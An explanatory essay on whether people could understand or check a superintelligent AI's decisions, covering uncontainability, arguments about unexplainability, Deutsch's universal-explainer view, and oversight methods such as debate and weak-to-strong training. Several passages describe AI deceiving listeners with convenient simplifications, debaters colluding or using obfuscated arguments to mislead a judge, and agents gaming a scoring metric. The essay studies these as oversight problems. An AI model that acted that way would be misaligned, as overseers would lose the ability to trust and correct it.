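An agent is cognitively uncontainable when people cannot imagine all the options open to it. The term comes from researchers at MIRI. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, also describes a strong form, in which people would not recognise a winning option even if they saw it.

Its example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might not think of running cold river water over the surfaces inside, but they would understand the idea if a neighbour suggested it. A blueprint for an air conditioner would be much harder to understand. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, releases the heat outdoors and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Someone who does not know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, has no reason to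 expect the machine to cool anything.

This example works only if nobody runs the machine or explains it. An eleventh-century reader would feel the cold air if somebody ran it, and could come to understand it with perhaps several years of lessons, because people then had much the same brains as people now and lacked only the knowledge. *Strong uncontainability*, a longer treatment of the idea, leaves open whether a superintelligence would have abilities that nobody could explain to people even after they had seen them, as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee. The air conditioner example shows that people may fail to recognise a good option in advance, but not that they could never comprehend it.

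Failing to recognise options in advance would still be serious. If an AI system orders a set of chemicals, laboratory staff who do not know the relevant reaction cannot tell from the list whether the product will be a medicine or a poison. They could find out by making it, but by then it may be too late to prevent harm.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* says such surprises are more likely in "rich" domains, where extra computing power keeps turning up better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because people can explore all of it. Guessing a long random password is not rich either, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one, so a superintelligence could do little except keep guessing. Human psychology is rich and poorly understood, and the tricks people have found for manipulating each other were often surprising.

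*Strong uncontainability* also gives a historical argument. People in the tenth century could not have predicted the limits of twentieth-century technology, so people today should hesitate to predict the limits of a superintelligence. However, chemists now understand ordinary reactions well enough to be confident that no amount of intelligence would find a reaction that turns lead into gold. The apparent absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence against some extreme technologies, such as faster-than-light travel.

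These arguments are compatible, because a superintelligence may have many unrecognisable options in persuasion and few in elementary chemistry. But people may know the laws that govern a domain and still not recognise what a design does. For example, a modern computer chip obeys well-tested physics, yet most physicists could not tell from its layout what it is for.

A system can find an option that nobody imagined without being more intelligent than people. As Arbital points out, a less capable program can surprise people simply by searching among options they rarely consider.

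### The argument from compression

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions by modern AI systems are unexplainable. A decision may depend on billions of numbers inside a neural network. As in his mortgage example, a complete list of them would be useless, so an explanation has to be shorter than the system while keeping everything relevant to the decision. Yampolskiy treats this as lossless compression, which rewrites data in a shorter form from which a computer can recover the original exactly. He represents the input and system together as a string of bits, and concludes that some decisions cannot be explained because no method can shorten every string.

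That fact follows from counting. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter ones: the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Eight strings cannot each have a different shorter replacement, so at least one has none. In general, there are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones.

Most strings resist any large saving. To shorten an N-bit string by 20 bits or more, we need a replacement of at most N − 20 bits. The number of such replacements is

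1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻²⁰ = 2ᴺ⁻¹⁹ − 1.

Dividing this by the 2ᴺ strings we want to shorten gives less than 1/2¹⁹, so fewer than one string in 500,000 can have a replacement that is 20 bits shorter. Twenty bits is less than three letters of ordinary computer text.

The count is correct, but it treats every string as equally likely. Almost all of those strings look like random noise, and the things people want to explain usually do not. Ordinary compression programs shorten English text considerably because letters and words follow patterns. A good decision also depends on patterns in the world, since without them the system would have had nothing to learn. We cannot determine from the count whether a particular decision resembles English text or noise.

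A short description can also be hard to understand. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, so a short training program, with a record of the random numbers it used, could in principle reproduce the network exactly. This would compress the network enormously, but reading the training program would not explain why AlphaGo Zero made a particular move. Yampolskiy himself quotes a paper by Hernández-Orallo which says that the length of the shortest description measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

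Another problem with asking for an exact account of the system is that people can comprehend why a decision is good without knowing how the system reached it. They can see why the queen sacrifice wins even if the network that found it contains a billion numbers. Yampolskiy mentions experiments in which people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for what they had done. Those reasons are poor evidence of what caused the actions, but other people can still judge whether the actions were good.

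In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) gives a more careful version of the compression argument. Rao measures a system's complexity by the length of the shortest program that does exactly what the system does, and counts any simpler program that approximates the system as an explanation. Every such explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it were right for all of them, it would do exactly what the system does and be shorter than the shortest program that does so, which is impossible.

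Rao also shows that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose we explain a mortgage program by dividing each fact about an applicant into ten ranges and stating the decision for every combination. Two facts give 100 combinations, and a hundred facts give 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

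But an applicant who wants to know why they were refused does not need all 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Rao proves that a local explanation, which only has to be accurate for cases similar to the one being explained, can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole system. For example, the explanation "We refuse applicants with your income who have missed three payments" may be accurate for nearly everyone in a similar position but wrong for a millionaire.

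Some decisions may have no short explanation even locally. Suppose a system weighs 10,000 independent considerations of equal importance and recommends a policy if more of them favour it than oppose it. If we learn that ten of them favour the policy, the chance that the system recommends it rises only from about 50% to about 54%. Any short list of reasons would be misleading, because the recommendation depends on the total. People could understand the method and check the addition, but they could not grasp the case for the policy the way they grasp the case for the queen sacrifice.

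Yampolskiy considers whether a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. He argues that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which could be dangerous. The size of the loss depends on how much better the unexplainable decisions are. If a policy with clear reasons would save 99 lives and one without them would save 100, many governments would sensibly choose the first.

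### Long explanations and limited minds

Yampolskiy argues that people could not understand some of a superintelligent AI's explanations, even if those explanations were exact. His ideal explanation is a proof that the decision is correct. Proofs can be arbitrarily long, so some would be too long for anybody to read, and others would be too complex for anybody to understand. Engineers could in principle convert any neural network into an enormous tree of "if" statements, and people could read each statement without understanding the whole.

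The argument from length is sound but limited, because the size of the tree exaggerates how hard a single decision is to follow. A tree a hundred yes-or-no questions deep can have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, endings. But any one decision follows a single path of only a hundred questions, which a person could read in a few minutes. The path might still make no sense if the questions were about obscure combinations of numbers, but the difficulty would then come from what the questions mean rather than the size of the tree.

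Yampolskiy relies partly on intelligence tests to argue that some explanations would be too difficult for humans. He points out that applicants to graduate programmes in mathematics average 163 on the quantitative part of a standard entrance exam, compared with 148 for applicants in history. He infers that some subjects require more cognitive ability than others. A concept that required an IQ of 250 would then be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high.

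But IQ scores compare people with one another and do not measure how difficult an idea is. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. If scores follow the normal curve, only about one person in 10²³ would reach it. The absence of such a person follows from how the scale works, and nobody has identified a concept that requires such a score. The exam averages reflect who applies to each programme, not what the historians could learn with enough time and good teachers. Yampolskiy also accepts that understanding an idea takes less intelligence than inventing it. For example, teenagers now learn calculus at school, though it took Newton and Leibniz to invent it.

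He also compares people to small children. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from hears about seeds and eggs instead of DNA, and a younger one may hear about a stork. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between a superintelligence and an adult would be at least as wide, so adults would also hear simplifications or lies.

The comparison is less discouraging than it looks, since the five-year-old may study genetics fifteen years later. But children's brains mature as they learn, and adults' brains won't develop in a similar way. To show that adults could never understand a superintelligence's reasons, Yampolskiy would need an example of a concept that no adult could learn however long they studied. Neither the comparison with children nor IQ tests are evidence of such a concept.

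Yampolskiy's argument from Gödel's theorem does not show that a superintelligence would make decisions humans could not follow. He matches decisions with mathematical statements and explanations with proofs. Since some true statements have no proof, he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But he admits that the matching may not preserve what the decisions mean. Few decisions depend on an unprovable statement, and if one did, the superintelligence could not prove that statement within the same formal system either.

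His warning about deception is more persuasive. If people can follow only a simplified explanation, they may be unable to tell an honest simplification from a misleading one. A child told that storks bring babies, for example, cannot tell that the parents mean no harm. A system that understood its listeners could also choose the explanation they were most likely to believe.

### Checking a result without knowing why it holds

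The most recent version of the case relies on physics. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, a paper from the technology company ByteDance, starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least a minimum amount of heat. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A mind that runs on limited power can therefore process only a limited amount of information in a given time. If P is its power and Δt the time available, the limit is

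B ≈ (P / kT ln 2) × Δt.

Li treats B as the complexity of the largest step a mind can grasp at once. To understand a more complex decision, a person has to break it into a chain of steps that each fit within this limit. A far more powerful superintelligence could grasp the same decision in a single step. If its strategy were "algorithmically irreducible", people could not break it up at all. They could see that the strategy worked, for example because it won the game, but they could never know why. Li calls this asymmetry "Check-but-never-Know". Li's main example is a move AlphaGo made in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake.

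The physical limit is far too high to explain why people fail to understand things. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature gives a limit of roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second under the formula. A neural network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so by this measure a person could take in the whole network more than 400 million times a second. People are actually limited by their memory, attention and reading speed, which all fall far short of the physical limit.

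The formula does not support the word "never" either. B grows in proportion to Δt, so a person with ten times as long to think has a limit ten times as high. Li also argues that minds with limited capacity can represent very complex things by combining simple, reusable parts, as people do in language and mathematics. A person who cannot hold a whole proof in mind can understand one lemma, name it and use it in the next. Li's conclusion therefore depends entirely on the strategy being irreducible, and the paper does not show that any useful strategy is.

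Li also claims that a system must become harder for people to interpret as its predictions approach the best possible accuracy. The history of science contains clear exceptions. Kepler's ellipses, for example, predicted the planets' positions more accurately than the older systems of circles upon circles, and were simpler.

An irreducible strategy would be like a random forty-digit code that opens a safe. Anyone can check that the code works, but no one, not even the superintelligence, could say why it is this code and not another, because there is no further reason. The superintelligence would only have remembered the code or found it by trial. When a strategy instead works because of some pattern in the world, the system could try to teach people that pattern. Deutsch disagrees with Yampolskiy and Li mainly about whether people could always learn it, given enough time and small enough steps.

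## The case that humans can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, no mind could be of a higher kind than ours. An AI might think faster and remember more, but people could in principle understand all its reasons.

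Deutsch expects more from an explanation than correct predictions. According to *Book Review*, a long summary of his book, a good explanation accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary, so that changing any part would ruin it. The theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold is easy to test, but it is a bad explanation because it gives no reason why the dose should be one kilogram instead of two.

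### Deutsch's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Given enough time and memory, a human brain can carry out any computation that any other physical object can.
2. Brains therefore differ from other computing hardware only in speed and memory, and tools can supply more of both.
3. If some concept were still out of reach, it would belong to a realm that only superhumans could explain. Believing in such a realm is equivalent to believing in the supernatural.
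4. An AI with general intelligence would therefore be another universal explainer, with the same range as a human.

Step 1 comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described machines that read and write symbols on a tape by following simple rules, and showed that one of them, the universal machine, can imitate all the others. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, Deutsch points out that people can imitate it too, because they can follow the same rules in their heads. No known machine can compute anything that the universal machine can't. A quantum computer finishes some calculations much faster, but an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could do them all.

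To support step 2, Deutsch likes to quote a remark attributed to Einstein, "my pencil and I are more clever than I". He expects people eventually to add computing hardware to their brains.

Step 3 is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Perhaps aliens have special brain parts that give them concepts people lack. Deutsch told the podcaster Patel in *David Deutsch* that any such part would itself be a computer, connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. Engineers could build a device that calculated the same signals and connect it to a human brain, giving the person the same concepts.

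Deutsch thinks people differ in kind from chimpanzees. Apes can copy complicated behaviour without knowing why it works, whereas people explain things, and he regards explaining as a general procedure that works on any subject. He compares it to a number system. Ten digits, with a rule that a digit's value depends on its position, can represent every whole number. Twenty digits would make large numbers shorter to write but wouldn't represent any new ones. If explanation is like this, a superintelligence might have shorter explanations than people do but none that people couldn't reach.

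### What Deutsch says about AI

Deutsch distinguishes existing AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which he called the two opposites. He told Sana that language models had roughly doubled his writing speed, but that he saw no sign of AGI. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of AGI.

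Deutsch thinks an AGI would be a person and that forcing it to work for people would be slavery. He told the podcaster Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that if AGI ever brought disaster, the most plausible cause would be a slave revolt. He doesn't expect an AGI to improve itself so fast that people can't keep up, because better hardware requires slow experiments.

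Deutsch agrees with Vinge that people cannot predict what greater knowledge will bring. If they could predict a discovery in detail, they would already have made it. In 1900 nobody would have predicted that people in 2000 would generate electricity from uranium. But people understood nuclear power once they had discovered it.

Deutsch's claim that an AGI would be our equal does not cover a system that finds good decisions but cannot explain anything. People would have to work out the explanations for themselves. Deutsch thinks they always could, because he holds that every regularity in nature has an explanation. If a tax reliably reduces poverty, for example, there is a reason it does, even if the AI that recommended it cannot state that reason.

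### Running a program without understanding it

Being able to carry out any computation is not enough for understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers may be excellent even though the person doesn't know what they mean. Someone could run a modern language model by hand in the same way. A model with a trillion parameters needs roughly two trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. At one operation a second, this would take more than 60,000 years, and the person still wouldn't know why the model produced that word.

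Deutsch has had a milder version of this experience in his own field. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer find one item among a million unsorted ones in about 800 steps, where an ordinary computer would need half a million on average. Deutsch told Sana he can go through the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition for why it does.

These examples don't refute Deutsch, because he doesn't claim that computing is understanding. He told Patel that his argument has a hardware half and a software half. Universal computation shows only that the hardware is no obstacle. Whether people can reach every explanation depends on the program the brain runs, and here the argument is much weaker. Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had defined exactly what such machines do. Nobody has a comparable definition of explaining, and Deutsch says that nobody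 understands, even in principle, what kind of program an AGI would be. He therefore has no proof that the brain's program can reach every explanation.

Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, apes fail to learn trigonometry mainly because they have the wrong program, and people might likewise have a program that misses some explanations. Deutsch would reply that a mind can either explain things or it can't, and that there is no higher level of ability. This may be true, but it is a conjecture about a program that nobody can yet describe.

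### Finite lives and small memories

Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit what people can do. He told Patel that nobody could solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe, but he regards this as a practical limit. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, Deutsch observed that the chip in a washing machine is a universal computer. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on it. He was more interested in what a machine can do with the resources it has.

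A large enough difference in quantity can amount to a difference in kind for someone making a decision. Suppose the case for a policy depends on thirty considerations. If they interact only in pairs, there are 435 pairs, which a person could review in a little over seven hours at one minute each. If any combination can matter in its own way, there are more than a billion combinations, and reviewing them at the same rate would take about 2,000 years. A notebook wouldn't help much, because it stores the considerations without letting anyone think about more of them at once.

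A computer could go through the combinations quickly, but then it is unclear who has understood the policy. A physicist who uses a computer to solve an equation and then reasons about the solution has clearly understood something. If the computer does all the reasoning and prints "adopt the policy", any understanding belongs to the computer, or perhaps to the person and the computer together, just as Einstein's remark credits the extra cleverness to Einstein with his pencil. Brain implants might make the computer's reasoning part of the person's own thought. But the claim would then be that people could become beings who understood the policy, which would do little to help a parliament that has to vote on it next month.

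Patel also asked whether everyone can understand what the cleverest people can. He cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with serious brain defects. He said the others lack the background or the wish to learn, like a colleague of his who would love to speak Mandarin but will never put in the work. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch answered that the genes might work indirectly, for example by affecting how adults treat a child.

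The twin studies are good evidence that people differ in ability for partly genetic reasons, but someone who learns slowly may still be able to learn anything eventually. However, if someone studies a subject for years without understanding it, Deutsch can say that they lacked the right background or didn't want it enough. He could explain any failure this way, so it is hard to know what evidence could count against universality in practice. He accepts that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble.

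### Concepts that people might be unable to form

Several philosophers and scientists think that humans can never grasp some concepts, a limit called cognitive closure. The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the standard account in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that people cannot form a concept of it. He argues that people can observe their experiences through introspection, but not their brains. They perceive the brain through their senses as an object in space, and nothing they could observe or infer about such an object would explain experience.

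The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people have some idea how to investigate, from mysteries, which may be permanently beyond them. Rats can learn complicated mazes but not one that requires them to turn at every prime number. Chomsky sees no reason why humans, who are also animals, would be free of such limits. He argues that limits come with abilities, since the innate structure that lets children learn a human language from little evidence also makes other possible languages hard for them to acquire. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded more generally that a mind will be unable to think some thoughts if its innate structure restricts the concepts available to it.

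A limit on one mental ability doesn't necessarily limit the whole mind, though. Linguists can describe languages that no child would pick up naturally, and students can learn the rules slowly, as a puzzle. To establish that a concept is beyond human understanding, Chomsky and Fodor would need to show that no combination of human abilities could reach it. Innate structure makes such limits likely, but we can't infer from it where they are.

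The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that there may be facts humans can never state or comprehend, such as what echolocation feels like to a bat. Few decisions would depend on such facts. An engineer who wants a wind turbine that doesn't distress bats needs to know which sounds make them flee, and experiments can show that. Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosophical critic of the idea that some truths are closed to human minds, thought outside observers could discover far more about a bat's experience than Nagel allowed.

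Dennett's main objection, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), is that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it isn't puzzled, because it cannot understand the question either. People understand questions about consciousness well enough to be puzzled by them. Dennett asked for a clear case of a creature that could be baffled by a question and would remain baffled by the true answer. He also pointed out that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, and asked why they should be unable to understand the ones that best explain consciousness.

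But an infinite range can still leave things out. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, but they include no odd ones. Similarly, people might be able to understand infinitely many sentences and still be unable to understand some explanations.

Another example of Nagel's, from *The View from Nowhere* (1986), comes close to meeting Dennett's demand for a clear case. Nagel imagined adults with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. They could still ask why clocks on navigation satellites run at a different rate from clocks on the ground, but they would not understand the true answer. Nagel suggested that other beings might understand things we can't, just as we understand things these adults can't. Deutsch would call the adults' limitation a hardware defect that a repair or an implant could fix. But that concedes that a mind can ask questions,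 use language and explain many things, yet be unable to understand some explanations without physical changes to the brain. He would then need a reason to think that a healthy adult brain can understand every explanation without such changes.

### Is a limit on human understanding supernatural?

Deutsch's strongest charge against closure is that it resembles belief in gods. He told Sana that a realm inaccessible to people is no different from a Mount Olympus whose summit is off limits because supernatural beings live there. This is unfair to McGinn, who thinks consciousness has a natural explanation that the human mind is unsuited to finding. A phenomenon can be natural and still be beyond a species' understanding, as electricity is for cats.

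The charge works better as advice about method. If scientists may blame human limits whenever they are stuck, they can give up on any problem. Deutsch therefore demands an explanation of why a supposed limit exists, like the one mathematicians give when they prove a statement undecidable. Even such a proof may leave room for understanding. Deutsch told Patel that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could calculate, people could still call it f(x) and study its properties.

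*Book Review* also quotes at length his more general argument that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no amount of knowledge could bring something about, that impossibility would be a regularity, explained by a law of nature or a consequence of one. But this doesn't rule out closure, because the way human brains form concepts is also a consequence of the laws of nature, and it might stop people from understanding something.

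Evolution gives some reason to expect limits to human understanding. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that most physicists use quantum mechanics because it works, even though they can't make sense of it. Deutsch believes he can make sense of it with the theory that every possible outcome happens in some universe, but few physicists share his confidence. The physicist Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, complains that Deutsch does not do justice to the alternatives.

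The evolutionary argument shows that we have no guarantee of understanding everything, but it doesn't show that we can't. People can do calculus, even though natural selection did not shape them for it. Deutsch suggests that creativity evolved to help people work out what others meant by their words and actions, which required guessing at hidden reasons, and that people later used the same ability to explain the rest of nature. Quantum mechanics is also a doubtful example of closure, since physicists disagree about what it means and may yet settle the matter.

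Neither side has proved its case. The philosophers make it plausible that there are concepts people can't grasp, but they have no confirmed example. Most of their candidates concern consciousness, not the economic policies, drug designs and military strategies that people might want an AI to choose. Deutsch's optimism fits the record of science so far, but past successes can't show that people will be able to understand everything.

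### Catching up with one decision at a time

Even if Deutsch is right, people could lose badly to an AI. The mathematician Häggström (2022), commenting below his own post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, attacked Deutsch's statement that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense". He joked that, by the same reasoning, he could not lose at chess to the world-class player Magnus Carlsen, because both of them are universal explainers. Another commenter fairly objected that Deutsch never said people couldn't lose a war against robots. Deutsch's theory is about what people can eventually understand, but who wins a war is surely important too, and that may depend on who understands something first.

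The same commenter quoted Elliot Temple, a writer who defends Deutsch's ideas, as saying that an AGI with a thousand times the computing power of a brain would be very roughly as good as a thousand people. This probably understates the advantage of speed. Deutsch told Sana that two lifetimes of thinking, one after the other, would be worth more than two copies of him thinking at once, since the copies would do much the same work. He added that humans can have fast computers too. But a faster laptop speeds up a person's calculations while barely speeding up their thinking, so people could match an AGI's speed only with brain hardware that doesn't yet exist.

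Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person and spends a day on each decision, and understanding a decision takes a tenth of the thought needed to reach it. Each decision would take a person 100 days to understand, so one person could follow three or four of the year's 365 decisions. A hundred people could keep up by studying different ones, but keeping up with a thousand copies of the AI would take 100,000 people.

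Adding people helps much less if each decision builds on the one before, because nobody could understand Tuesday's decision without first understanding Monday's. Unless people could divide up the study of a single decision, they would need a century to follow what the AI had decided in a year, even though they could understand each decision in the chain.

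## The case that decisions can be checked without being understood

If people would need a century to understand what an AI decided in a year, they may do better to check its decisions than to study them. Researchers in scalable oversight hope to find ways for weaker judges to supervise more capable systems. They rely on the fact that checking an answer often takes much less ability than finding it.

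### Finding and checking

Suppose somebody wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If they try the prime numbers in order, the first 22 fail and the 23rd, 83, works, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone given this answer can check it with one multiplication, without knowing how it was found or trusting the person who found it.

As numbers get larger, finding their prime factors gets harder much faster than checking them does. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method would let existing computers recover the primes from their product in a human lifetime.

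P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding that evidence takes far longer. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

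Some answers come without any such evidence. If an AI presents a delivery route as the shortest possible, the company can easily measure it, but this doesn't show that no shorter route exists.

### Testing a stronger prover

An interactive proof lets a weak verifier test a powerful prover by asking it unpredictable questions. In a standard example, a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even without being able to see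 the difference.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. They disregard how persuasive the answer sounds and accept it only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If a false claim has at most a one-in-four chance of getting past each check, it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past five independent checks. Five checks that all rely on the same faulty database are not independent, and are hardly better than one.

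### Debate between two AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI to find faults that a human judge would miss. In a zero-sum debate, two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that, in debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

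For example, two AIs might debate where somebody should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, not everything that could be said about the two places. But because each side has chosen its strongest reply, this exchange is evidence about how the others would have gone, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which is better.

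Debaters can settle much larger questions by repeatedly splitting them. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 2²⁰ (1,048,576), when there are 82,025. She also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had given correct counts throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

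Irving and colleagues proved how far debate could go in principle by treating the judge as a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. If one AI presents evidence x₁ about a question q, the answer is "yes" when some x₁ convinces the judge. If a second AI can reply with x₂, the answer is "yes" when some x₁ convinces the judge whatever the reply. With more turns, the condition for "yes" becomes

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1,

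where ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer every question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge runs its program without mistakes. Real debaters have limited computing power, and human judges get tired and have biases. Two copies of the same AI might also cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing. Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy, and say experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people.

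Earlier work showed that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but that method works by turning the problem into algebra, which nobody knows how to do with a question like "Is this tax fair?" Debate requires only a judge who can answer the small questions the debate ends on.

The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation with s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down every gate's output, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads about log₂ s bits to identify the gate, then three more for its two inputs and its output, or about 33 bits in total for a billion gates. But the proof again assumes all-powerful debaters.

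### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob had to know which of Alice's figures was false. A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly find out with a standard test that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, so Bob can't tell which interval to challenge. If he picks the wrong one, Alice wins. In this case a judge could run the test too, but for many questions no such test exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation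 with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that arguments of this kind arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

Their solution no longer requires Bob to locate the flaw. Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now gives the probability that each one is true, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If one claim in ten is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably challenge a true claim, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little. The paper proves that an honest Bob can hold his own, on average, against a dishonest Alice without using vastly more computing power than she does.

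In exchange, Alice's argument has to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. The paper measures this with a number ρ. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion can have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10. The conclusion could then be certainly false even though each part has only a 10% chance of being wrong, because we might know that exactly one part is wrong without knowing which.

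The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones, so it would sometimes reject a good decision whose justification is a long chain of uncertain steps. The bound on Bob's computation also grows quickly with the number of claims Alice makes at once. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims in each round, which is about a billion for ten claims. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

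### Weak teachers and strong students

Another approach uses weak supervision to train a strong system and hopes that the system will do better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small AI model in place of the human supervisor. They had the small model label examples, including its mistakes, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels:

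performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Researchers trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confidence in its own answers, even where they differed from the weaker model's labels. This was probably because GPT-4 could already do these tasks and the labels only had to indicate which one to perform. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task that matters more for supervising AI.

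Burns and colleagues also warn that their experiment may be easier than the real problem. A superhuman model might be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so learn to repeat them. The models in the experiment had also learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, but no such text would exist for superhuman abilities.

Later work has improved the results but not clearly solved the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that two of the company's researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days of work with small models. A group of AI agents then recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. Anthropic also found that the agents had gamed the scoring in ways the researchers did not anticipate.

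A weak supervisor may be able to improve a stronger model's answers without judging whether they are right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answer and the strong model revises it. The strong model performed better both when it only read the criticism and when the researchers used the criticism in training. Similarly, someone who can't write a legal contract might notice an ambiguous clause and leave the lawyer to fix it.

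### Experiments with debate

The best-known evidence for debate is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. The AI debaters could read it and show the judges verified quotations. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Human judges chose correctly 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

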